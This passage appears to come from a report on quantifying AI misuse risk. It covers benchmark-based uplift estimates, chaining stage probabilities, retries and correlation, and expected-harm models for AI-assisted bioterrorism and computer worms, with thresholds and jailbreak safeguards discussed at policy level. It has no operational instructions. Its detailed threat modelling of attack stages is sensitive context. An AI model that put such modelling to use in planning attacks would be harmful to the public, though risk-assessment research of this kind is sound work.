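SaferAI considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, looking for realistic tasks that assessors could rank by difficulty and that the best models could not yet solve completely. It chose Cybench and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. Neither tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, for example with deceptive messages.

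Yet the phishing scenario, which depends on social engineering, had the largest rise. The simulated experts attributed this to models' ability to write personalised emails and gather information about targets. Solving a hacking exercise demonstrates neither ability, so the experts must have been treating the exercise as a sign of how advanced the model was in general.

This is reasonable as long as a model's different skills improve together. But if a developer trained a new model to write better code without making it more persuasive, its higher Cybench score would still raise the estimated risk from phishing. And if another model were far more persuasive than its predecessor but no better at hacking, the estimate would stay the same.

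A benchmark can mislead even when it tests the relevant skills. Some Cybench exercises took people a long time because they were tedious rather than difficult. AI models also don't always solve exercises in order of difficulty, yet the assessors had to convert Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% into a single "hardest task". The choice of benchmark matters too, since the human experts' estimates rose more steeply across the BountyBench tasks than across the Cybench tasks. BountyBench may be closer to real attacks, or SaferAI may have picked tasks from it that covered a wider range of difficulty.

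The other problem is saturation, which happens when models score too close to the maximum for a benchmark to distinguish them. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% or 60% in late 2025 (SaferAI's study gives both figures). Models that can complete a 32-step simulated attack, as several did in 2026, can probably solve nearly all of Cybench.

Once a model has solved every exercise, it is at the end of the experts' curve, and a later model gets the same estimate even if it can also run a whole intrusion by itself. SaferAI's highest estimates therefore become a minimum for more capable models. Assessors then need a harder benchmark and a new set of expert answers, because a judgement about one set of tasks doesn't carry over to another. Murray and colleagues preferred benchmarks to uplift trials partly because trial results go out of date quickly, but Cybench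 may not have lasted much longer than trial results do. Simulated networks such as The Last Ones would match the later stages of an intrusion more closely, but like Cybench, they don't test social engineering.

Assessors can ask experts about the final outcome instead of matching benchmarks to individual stages. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters about biological risk. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study.

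Experts who answer such a question can consider routes and reactions that are missing from a list of stages. But readers can't tell from the fivefold increase which stage the experts expected the model to make easier, so they don't know which trial would test the estimate. The large laboratory trial described earlier did test expert estimates, and it showed that specialists and forecasters had greatly overestimated how many novices with AI models would succeed. They had been estimating the effect of existing models on tasks that the researchers could describe exactly, which is much easier than making most of the estimates in this section.

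## Combining the stages into one probability

Assessors combine the estimates for each stage, whether from tests, trials or experts, into a probability of end-to-end success. The calculation is short, and most mistakes come from using the wrong numbers.

### The product rule and the rule for alternatives

Suppose 100 people start a project, 50 of them pass the first stage, and 10 of those 50 pass the second. The chance of passing both is 10 in 100. That equals the chance of passing the first stage (50 in 100) multiplied by the chance that someone who has passed it also passes the second (10 in 50). A third stage adds another factor, the share of those 10 who pass it, and so on:

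P(success) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

Here S₁ means success at the first stage. The formula is the product rule, or chain rule, of probability. The milestone method applies it to AI agents, and SaferAI's Bayesian networks apply it to human attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to propose common danger thresholds for AI companies, and notes that the formula is exact as long as each factor is conditional on all the earlier stages.

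Alternatives need a different rule. If an attacker can try two routes, the attempt fails only if both fail. When failure on one route doesn't affect the other, the chance that at least one works is:

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

Suppose an intruder has a 30% chance of getting into a network with a deceptive message and a 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw. An intruder who tries both has a 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%, chance of getting in, if the attempts are independent. An intruder who has time for only one has a 30% chance at best. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls the first case OR and the second CHOICE.

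Assessors can use the rules together. In The Last Ones, for example, a model starts inside the simulated network. If a model that finishes 60% of its runs had to get in first, and had a 44% chance of doing so, its overall chance of finishing would fall to 26%.

### Why help matters most at the weakest stage

A hypothetical project has five stages, whose conditional chances of success are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. The chance of completing it is their product, 3.8%. If an AI model raises the third stage's chance from 0.2 to 0.6, the total triples to 11.3%. If the model instead raises the first from 0.9 to 1, the total rises by only a ninth, to 4.2%.

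Multiplying any stage's chance of success by some factor multiplies the total probability by the same factor, but stages differ in how far their chances can rise. A 20% chance can rise at most fivefold before it reaches 100%, while a 90% chance can rise only 1.11-fold. The table shows what happens if a model halves the chance of failure at one stage and changes nothing else.

| Stage | Chance of success | Chance with half the failures | New total | Largest possible increase in the total |
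|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 4.0% | 1.11-fold |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 5.7% | 2-fold |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | 11.3% | 5-fold |
| 4 | 60% | 80% | 5.0% | 1.67-fold |
| 5 | 70% | 85% | 4.6% | 1.43-fold |

To reduce the number of questions for its experts, SaferAI didn't ask them to re-estimate any stage that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. Skipping one such stage has little effect on the estimate, because making it certain would raise the overall probability by at most 18%. The shortcut is less safe in a long chain, because making five such stages certain could more than double the overall probability.

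Modest help at every stage can also raise the total more than a breakthrough at one. If the model halved the chance of failure at all five stages, the total would rise to 29%, almost eight times the starting figure. An assessor who looks only for the bottleneck would see the threefold gain at the third stage and miss the gains at the other four. But better performance at individual steps doesn't always mean that more people finish. In the large laboratory trial, novices with models did better at nearly every step, yet no more of them finished than novices without models.

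### Stages that succeed or fail together

The easiest mistake is to multiply the average chances of passing each stage. Suppose half the people who attempt a five-stage project are skilled and pass each stage with a chance of 0.9, and the other half are unskilled and pass each with a chance of 0.1. The average chance at every stage is 0.5, which gives 3.1% for all five (0.5⁵). But the skilled half finishes 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and the unskilled half almost never, so 29.5% of all attempts succeed, nearly ten times the first estimate.

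The product rule works here if each factor is the chance of passing a stage given success at all the earlier ones. That chance is 50% only for the first stage. Nine in ten of those who pass it are skilled, so the group's chance of passing the second is 82%. The chances at the remaining stages are 89%, 90% and 90%, and multiplying all five gives 29.5%. Statisticians call stages like these correlated, because success at one makes success at another more likely.

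Multiplying averages can distort the estimate of uplift even more than the estimate of the total. Suppose a model raises the unskilled people's chance at each stage from 0.1 to 0.5 and does nothing for the skilled. The overall chance of success rises only from 29.5% to 31.1%, because the unskilled still complete all five stages only 3% of the time and the skilled already accounted for nearly all the successes. But the average chance at each stage rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so an assessor who multiplies averages will conclude that the overall chance has risen more than fivefold, from 3.1% to 16.8%.

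Correlation can come from defences and methods as well as from people. A company that neglects one defence has probably neglected others, so an intruder who gets through the first will often get through the next. An intruder may also have to move from one machine to another several times, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that a method that has worked once may work again. If four moves each had an independent 50% chance, the intruder would complete them all 6% of the time. If the first success made each later one 95% likely, the figure would be 43%. SaferAI therefore asks for a single estimate that covers every use of a tactic in an attack. This avoids multiplying the chances as if they were independent, but leaves the expert to make the difficult judgement about correlation by intuition.

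For different tactics, SaferAI asks its experts to assume success at the previous one only. This loses no information when the stages follow a strict order, since nobody reaches the fourth stage without passing the first three. But an expert who takes the question literally may overlook the evidence of skill from earlier successes. In the example with skilled and unskilled people, an expert who considered only one past success each time would answer 82% for every stage after the first, for a total of 23% instead of 29.5%. The problem is worse when the stages have no fixed order, because success at the "previous" tactic then doesn't guarantee success at all the others. SaferAI acknowledges that this is often the case in network attacks.

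Assessors can remove much of the correlation between stages by calculating the probability separately for skilled and unskilled attackers, then averaging the results. SaferAI partly does this by fixing the attacker's level in each scenario. It also fixes the AI model's benchmark score, so that all the estimates in one calculation refer to equally capable AI. Some correlation remains because attackers at the same level still differ. Anterola and colleagues state that their figures for each phase don't depend on the attacker's level and that they neglect correlation between stages. Their formula could accommodate both, but nobody has yet made the estimates it would need.

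Treating each stage as either a success or a failure is also a simplification. In practice, someone may finish a stage badly and have problems later as a result, or get only part of what they wanted and carry on. SaferAI calls its yes-or-no stages a first-order approximation, chosen to keep the number of estimates manageable.

### Retries and what a failure destroys

So far, each stage has allowed one attempt. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so at least one succeeds 89% of the time. If the attacker in the five-stage project can make ten such attempts at the third stage, the chance of completing the project without any AI rises from 3.8% to 16.9%.

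Retries also reduce how much a model's help raises the total probability. With only one attempt at the third stage, tripling the chance of success per attempt tripled the total. With ten attempts, it raises the total only from 16.9% to 18.9%, because a persistent attacker was already likely to get through that stage. The help now mainly saves time and materials, since the attacker needs fewer than two attempts on average instead of five. The second stage now has the lowest chance of success, at 50%.

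All this assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. A 20% success rate might instead mean that one person in five always succeeds and the others never do. Ten attempts by the same person then have the same 20% chance of success as one. Most real cases lie somewhere between 20% and 89%, and you can't tell where from a success rate measured on first attempts.

The probability of success also depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. An attacker who keeps all earlier progress and can try each stage up to ten times finishes the project 89% of the time, compared with 32% for one who has to start again after every failure and can attempt the whole project up to ten times. Both make at most 50 attempts at individual stages.

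Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how large this difference can be when success is rare. They consider a chain of k milestones and an attacker who can make B attempts in total. Each attempt is one try at one milestone and has a small chance p of success.

If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, finishing requires k successes in a row. Such a run could end at roughly B points in the series of attempts, and each has probability pᵏ, so the chance of finishing is about Bpᵏ. If the attacker keeps every milestone passed, the k successes can fall anywhere in the series. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, so the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!. Both approximations are good when the attacker has many attempts but is unlikely to finish, in the first case, or to pass even one milestone, in the second.

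With four milestones, a 1 in 1,000 chance of success at each attempt, and 100 attempts, the chance of finishing is about 1 in 10 billion if each failure destroys all progress. If failures destroy no progress, the chance is about 1 in 240,000, more than 40,000 times higher. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance of finishing in the first case and multiplies it by sixteen in the second.

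Many projects fall between these extremes because checkpoints protect some of the work. If the attacker could save progress once, after the second of the four milestones, the chance would be about 1 in 200 million. An intruder may lose everything at once if defenders discover them, whereas someone whose experiment fails may have enough material left to repeat it.

### One record, two conclusions

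The difference matters when evaluators draw conclusions from a test in which a model failed every time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues took an example from the DeepMind paper that introduced the milestone method. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra had each failed all ten unaided attempts at each of a task's four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts someone could make in the real world before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

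If each attempt had an 8.8% chance of success, forty failures in a row would still occur 2.5% of the time, so a record of forty failures can't rule out a rate that high at 97.5% confidence. If every failure restarts the project, it needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of about 1 in 16,600 at that rate. A series of 169 attempts contains 166 possible runs of four, so the record is enough to keep the estimated total risk just under 1% for 169 attempts. A more exact calculation by computer extends this to 185. If progress is kept after a failure, the same record is enough for only 10 attempts, because an eleventh pushes the chance of four successes above 1%.

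The gap depends heavily on the number of milestones and the number of tests. These figures use the same 1% limit and 97.5% confidence:

| Milestones | Failed tests at each | Attempts covered if every failure restarts the project | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

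With six milestones and sixty failed tests, a developer could claim that the record covers either more than 200,000 attempts or only 31. An assessor who doesn't know what a failure destroys would do better to rely on the last column.

Even those smaller numbers depend on three conditions. The attacker must pass the milestones in order, with no shortcut or other route, and must lose exactly as much progress after a failure as the calculation assumes. Every attempt must use up part of the budget. The chance of success on any attempt must be no higher than the rate in the test, whatever has happened before.

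The third condition is the hardest to meet. It rules out learning from mistakes, which is much of what a person hopes to get from an AI model after a failed attempt. It also rules out a hidden cause that affects all the attempts. Suppose in one campaign in ten the agent happens to know the right technique and passes every milestone, and in the other nine it passes none. Tests of fresh agents would show a 10% success rate at each milestone, which suggests a 1% chance of passing two milestones in two attempts. The true chance is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that a limit on the average success rate isn't enough, and present their Gemini figures as a calculation that is valid only if the conditions are met.

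### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think assessors shouldn't multiply the probabilities of stages. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this method can make almost any event look improbable, including events that later happened, and called this the multiple-stage fallacy.

His main example, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, is a forecast the statistician Nate Silver published in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

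Arbital criticizes Silver's conditional estimates. Trump's victory doesn't show that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen, and Arbital concedes that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. But if Trump had already won four times, he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and the figures for the last two stages should have reflected that. Silver certainly knew that the probabilities had to be conditional. Arbital's explanation is that people find it harder to revise their beliefs far enough when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

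Yudkowsky gives two other reasons why the totals come out low. Forecasters overlook alternative routes, so they require things that needn't happen. For example, Trump won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that Silver had listed as the sixth stage. People also avoid extreme probabilities. If a project has a 50% chance of success and an assessor divides it into twenty stages, the stages must average about 97%. A cautious expert who won't go above 90% for any stage will produce a total of at most about 12%. Someone who wants a low answer can add more stages. Yudkowsky called the method "a doomed methodology", said he had never used it, and advised against trying it.

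He had also criticised the blogger jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) replied that each probability had been conditional on all the earlier steps going right, and that jefftk knew of no alternative route likely enough to matter. Jefftk had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up, and had hoped to reach it, so he was not looking for a low answer. He accepted that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and take them fully into account, and thought this a good reason to trust such estimates less.

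But he still thought the method was better than guessing the total. Businesses routinely use it to estimate what share of people will get through a series of steps, and in his experience it works much better than a single overall guess. Listing the steps also counteracts the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their plans to go more smoothly than they do. He added that two failures don't show that a widely used method usually fails.

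The business comparison supports some parts of misuse assessment more than others. A company can count how many people who reached one step went on to the next, so it can measure conditional rates without imagining them. Milestone tests come close to this for AI agents, though their prepared starting points are a weakness. An expert who has to imagine a criminal group that has already passed six stages faces the same problem as Silver.

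There is evidence of error in both directions. The milestone estimates that Højmark and colleagues checked were too low when only the final answer counted, but specialists and forecasters predicted far more successes in the laboratory trial than occurred. Raising every multi-stage estimate to guard against the fallacy would have made the trial forecasts worse.

Multiplying stages can still produce a high probability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of premises to estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI systems that seek power at about 5%. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and adds that even this is probably too low, partly because of the fallacy. Readers can compare the factors to see where the two estimates differ, which they couldn't do from the totals alone.

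### Errors that make success look too likely

An assessor who forgot the third stage of the five-stage project would put the chance of completing it at 18.9% instead of 3.8%. A stage is easy to forget when it is dull, such as finding somewhere to work, or when it depends on practical skill that nobody has written down. Experts who make a single overall guess instead of dividing the project into stages may overlook the same stage without anyone noticing.

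Listing alternative routes to an outcome can also make an estimate too high. TFD, in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, points out that anyone who lists enough routes and slightly overestimates each can make the outcome look almost certain. If there are twenty independent routes, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 18%. An expert who finds 1% uncomfortably low and answers 5% for each will get 64%. In TFD's experience, people seldom do this calculation explicitly, and instead say that there are many ways for something to happen, which leaves the impression that it is likely.

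Correlation makes this worse, because routes often fail for the same reason. In the earlier example, half the people are skilled and half are not. If the five stages were instead five alternative routes, any one of which is enough, treating them as independent with an average chance of 0.5 each would give a 97% chance that at least one works. The true figure is 70%, because an unskilled person who fails on one route will probably fail on the others too. Ignoring differences in skill therefore makes a chain of necessary stages look harder than it is and a set of alternatives look easier. Most real projects contain both, so an assessor can't tell whether the total is too high or too low without calculating it separately for each kind of attacker.

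## From probability of success to expected harm

To turn a chance of success into an estimate of harm, assessors need to know how many people will try, how often each will try, and how much damage a success does. They multiply four terms:

Expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. Now suppose an AI model attracts another 100 groups, lets each group make eight attempts a year instead of five, and raises the chance of success to 1.5% and the average loss to $2.5 million. The expected harm rises 4.5-fold, to $90 million a year, although none of the four factors has doubled.

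AI can change each term. It can add actors by giving skills to people who lacked them, and add attempts by making each one cheaper. It can raise the chance of success by helping attackers at a stage where they are weak, and raise the harm by helping them reach larger targets or choose a more dangerous weapon. Defenders can use AI too, which may lower the last two terms.

Expected harm is an average. A 1% annual chance of an epidemic that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year, even though in most years nobody dies.

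### From a laboratory result to an epidemic

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance, made the most detailed public calculation of this kind for biology in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He asks what would follow if a trial found that AI models let many more science graduates make a virus. He considers only attacks by "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation, and only those that start an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The estimate therefore leaves out weapons that don't spread from person to person.

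His model has six terms. The first three together give the number of people who could carry out such an attack: how many people have a given education and enough money, what share of them could make a known virus in a laboratory, and what share of those could also overcome practical obstacles such as obtaining materials undetected. The fourth is the share who would try in a given year. The last two are the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

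In the scenario with AI, a trial finds that the share of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months has risen by 10 percentage points. AI models also help people write attack plans that a panel of national security judges considers satisfactory. The table gives his best guesses, with an arrow where AI changes them. The last row is the product of the others.

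| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable attempts per thousand years | 5.9 → 11.7 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |

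(The summary table in the report labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses these figures as success rates.)

Together, the three groups make about 8 capable attempts per thousand years without AI and 56 with it. Righetti puts the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic at about 20%, so the annual risk rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. He also drew a value for each term at random from a range, repeated this 100,000 times, and reports similar figures of 0.15% and 1.05%.

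In his simulations, AI raises the number of people who could make a virus and get past the obstacles about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but it raises the risk only sevenfold. The risk rises less because biology PhDs, who he assumes are much more likely to try, account for about three-quarters of the capable attempts without AI, and AI only doubles their laboratory success.

Keeping the groups separate matters because skill and willingness are positively correlated in this model. An assessor who multiplied the total number of capable people by the average willingness of all 220 million would underestimate the risk without AI by a factor of more than five.

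The trial result accounts for less than half of the sevenfold increase. If only the STEM graduates' laboratory success changed, the risk would about triple, to 0.47%. Adding the assumed improvements for the other two groups raises it to 0.68%. The rest comes from the assumption that STEM graduates and others would be twice as likely to try if they knew that AI improved their chances. Better help with planning adds nothing directly, because Righetti expects the lower average ability of the people who now reach that stage to roughly cancel its benefit.

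The scenario is also more demanding than it may sound. He estimates that only about a third of those who put in a month's work on such a project would continue for three months, and only 8% for a year, so a model can't raise the overall success rate much by helping only the most persistent. The large eight-week laboratory trial described earlier found no rise in completion with mid-2025 models.

### Willingness and the size of an epidemic

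Willingness is the hardest term to estimate because almost nobody has tried to cause an epidemic, so Righetti looked at comparable events. Known cases of people who pursued chemical, biological or similar weapons, and might have chosen an epidemic if they could, suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million STEM graduates. Publicly known attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest about 0.1 per million people. His estimate for STEM graduates is between the two, at 0.03, with a 90% range of 0.003 to 0.3.

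Public records may also miss most attempts. They contain about eight American incidents this century involving the poison ricin, or roughly one every three years. In interviews, some specialists felt strongly that the true rate was more than ten a year.

He uses natural epidemics as a guide to the number of deaths and assumes an average of 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Multiplying 2.5 million by the annual risk gives about 4,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 28,000 with it. His headline figures are about half as large, at 2,000 and 14,000.

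The difference arises because the headline figures are the medians of his simulations rather than the averages. If an assessor considers 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths equally plausible, the median is 10,000 but the average is 37,000. The average is the better measure of expected harm because it gives full weight to the worst outcomes, so the headline figures probably understate the expected deaths in his model.

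The range for the scenario with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. The estimated risk of an epidemic is almost as uncertain, at 0.15% to 13% a year with AI, which overlaps with the range without AI, 0.02% to 1.4%. Much of the uncertainty concerns terms that appear in both calculations, such as how many biology PhDs would try. If that number is ten times too high, it is too high in both, so the ratio between the two risks is more reliable than either figure alone. The overlap therefore doesn't mean that AI might have made no difference.

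In another scenario, AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses. The annual risk rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 because each epidemic is worse. An evaluation that measured only how many people could carry out an attack would miss this increase, because that number stays the same.

Increases in two terms can also be much more dangerous together than separately. When Righetti raised only the STEM graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. They stayed below 33,000 when he raised only the graduates' willingness, to one attempt a year per million, but exceeded 100,000 when he raised both.

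### Other estimates of the same risk

GovAI's web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives lower figures for the same model. In it, the annual risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damage. The summary is undated and doesn't explain the difference.

The two percentages match the medians from a survey of reviewers in the full report, but the death figure doesn't, because the reviewers' estimate rose by only 6,000. The summary's damage figure also comes to $12 million per death, whereas the full report values a life at $8.75 million and 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion. The summary is therefore probably from a different draft, though it is unclear which is later. The full report is the better source because it is peer-reviewed and shows how its figures were calculated.

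The reviewers were six specialists and five superforecasters. Righetti asked each to spend about five hours estimating the terms of the model and then to give an overall judgement, which could differ from the model's result. Their medians were close to his, but they had read his draft first, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their uncertainty grew as the calculation went on, with combined ranges covering roughly a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

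The larger survey described earlier, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* by the Forecasting Research Institute, did not show participants this model. Its 46 specialists considered thirteen AI capabilities. Most had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median specialist put the annual risk of any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

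The risk without AI is twice Righetti's. One might expect a higher figure because the question includes states and larger groups, although it also sets a higher minimum number of deaths. The surveys aren't fully independent, because he used some of the specialists' answers to set his ranges. He treated their answers on willingness as an upper limit, because some seemed unreasonably high and suggested that participants had misread the question. He used their answers on obtaining materials as a lower limit, partly because the question covered all STEM graduates, not just those who could make a virus.

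The specialists gave a higher figure, 1.5%, for AI that matches top virologists at troubleshooting than for half of non-experts being able to make a virus. This is odd, because making a virus is much closer to an attack than answering questions about one. They may have treated the test score as a sign that the model was very capable in general, much as SaferAI's simulated experts seem to have done with hacking exercises.

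The survey also asked how two safeguards would change the risk if half of non-experts could make the virus with AI. Companies would keep their models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), and the law would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. With both measures in place, the specialists' median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about 90% of the increase. The measures affect different parts of the equation, since the first limits who can use the model's help and the second makes materials harder to obtain. The forecast is less reassuring if an equally capable open-weight model exists, because its developer can't control what people do with their own copies.

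### Computer worms

There is more history to draw on for network attacks, including one case of a scarce capability suddenly becoming public. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the damage from worms that destroy or lock data. It identifies one main bottleneck, which is developing "elite exploits", programs that take control of widely used software remotely without the victim doing anything.

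In April 2017, a group leaked several such exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in the worms WannaCry, which caused roughly $1 billion in damage, and NotPetya, which caused roughly $10 billion. This suggests that once attackers have the exploit, the remaining stages are comparatively easy.

The history also provides evidence about people's willingness to attack. Between 1998 and 2005, when computer security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of machines. As security improved, such attacks became too hard for them. Halstead and Righetti infer that many people would release worms again if AI made it easier, though today's hackers may not have quite the same motives.

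Their scenario assumes that an open-weight AI model with no safeguards enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They estimate that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 such hackers, so between 2,500 and 25,000 people would gain this ability.

Multiplying estimates of capability, willingness and damage gave an increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year in the expected damage from the first major worm attack. Specialists and superforecasters also estimated the overall risk directly. The table shows their median answers for 2026.

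| | Without further AI progress | With AI that can help develop elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack causing at least $10 billion in damage, specialists | about 12% | 41% |
| Same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, specialists | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Both methods suggest a substantial increase, but Halstead and Righetti consider the survey answers for expected damage implausible. Between 2009 and 2025, two worms of this kind each caused at least $1 billion in damage, and together they averaged about $1 billion a year. The survey answers, shown in the first column, are at least ten times higher than that average.

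Small probabilities of enormous losses help explain the high answers. The median specialist put the probability of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at about 0.1%. If the damage were $5 trillion, this possibility would add $5 billion a year to the expected total. Few people can tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, but using the lower figure would reduce the total by $4.5 billion a year.

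The estimate of harm therefore needs as much scrutiny as the chance of success. WannaCry's spread slowed sharply after about seven hours because a researcher found and activated a "kill switch" in its code. Halstead and Righetti calculated that if infections had kept doubling every 1.2 hours and damage had grown in proportion, another twelve hours would have brought the total to more than $2 trillion.

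Halstead and Righetti reject that figure because a worm slows as it runs out of new machines to infect and as defenders disconnect computers. A company that has lost a tenth of its machines may also have stopped work already, so losing the rest costs it less. The insurance market Lloyd's limits how far a worm spreads within each company in its scenarios, and puts the damage at $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion as a rough upper limit on the damage from an attack today.

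The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per round, and they disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. They answered between July 2025 and January 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now find it difficult to rule out that an open-weight model without safeguards, as capable as Mythos, would meet the condition in their scenario.

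### What counts as serious

Even a precise estimate of expected harm doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable. Civil aviation has a numerical limit for its most serious failures, but AI developers mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Neither includes an estimate of how many people would use the help.

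OpenAI, which rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, does specify an amount of harm. Righetti quotes its definition of "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. He concludes that his first AI scenario, with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, would meet that definition.

But that depends on how one reads the definition, which gives no probability. If it refers to the size of a single event, every epidemic he models qualifies, including those that would happen without AI. If it refers to expected deaths per year, his figure of 2,000 without AI arguably qualifies too. Only the increase in expected harm shows what the AI model has added, and the definition sets no threshold for an unacceptable increase.

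Institutions also set different thresholds for catastrophic damage. According to Halstead and Righetti, the threshold is $1 billion in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and $100 billion for OpenAI. Another cyberattack like NotPetya, which caused $10 billion in damage, would meet the law's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind include cyberattacks in their safety frameworks, but Anthropic's 2026 policy does not.

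A developer could instead derive its threshold from expected harm. Suppose a regulator decided that no model should raise the annual risk of a lone-wolf epidemic by more than 0.1 percentage points. Using Righetti's best guesses, a model would reach that limit if it raised the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus by about 3 percentage points and nothing else changed. The developer could then test for that increase in an uplift trial.

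Such thresholds are hard to defend because they depend heavily on the assumed willingness to attack. The limit would be about 0.3 points if STEM graduates were ten times as willing, which is within his range, and about 32 points if they were a tenth as willing. The smaller increases would also be hard to detect in a trial. Detecting a 3-point rise from 6.6%, the control group's completion rate in the large laboratory trial, would take more than a thousand people per group.

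A developer that uses a capability threshold can skip these calculations, but it still makes the underlying judgement. If it adds safeguards when a model gives novices significant help, it implicitly assumes that enough novices would misuse the model to justify the safeguards. Publishing a rough estimate would let outsiders dispute that assumption, even if nobody trusted the exact figure.

### Attackers who adapt

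The equation is most misleading when an assessor changes one term and leaves the others alone. In its 2008 review of the US bioterrorism assessment, the National Research Council criticised mathematical errors and, more fundamentally, the failure to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries. The second criticism applies to the number of attempts and the choice of victim as well as to the choice of weapon, discussed earlier.

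A criminal group that spends $10,000 on each attempt and earns $100,000 from each success loses $2,000 per attempt on average if its chance of success is 8%, so it has no reason to continue. If an AI model raises the chance to 12%, the group makes $2,000 per attempt on average. It may then make as many attempts as it can, and others may join in. An assessor who holds the number of attempts fixed will miss this and conclude that the harm increases by only half. Cutting the cost of an attempt to less than $8,000 would also make the attack profitable, even if the chance of success stayed at 8%.

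A more profitable attack can also displace others. Halstead and Righetti doubt that criminals who want money would choose a worm, because more targeted attacks suit them better. If AI made worms easier for them, the number of worm attacks might barely change. If AI made another kind of attack more profitable, some of the new attacks would replace old ones. Counting all the new harm as additional would then overstate the effect.

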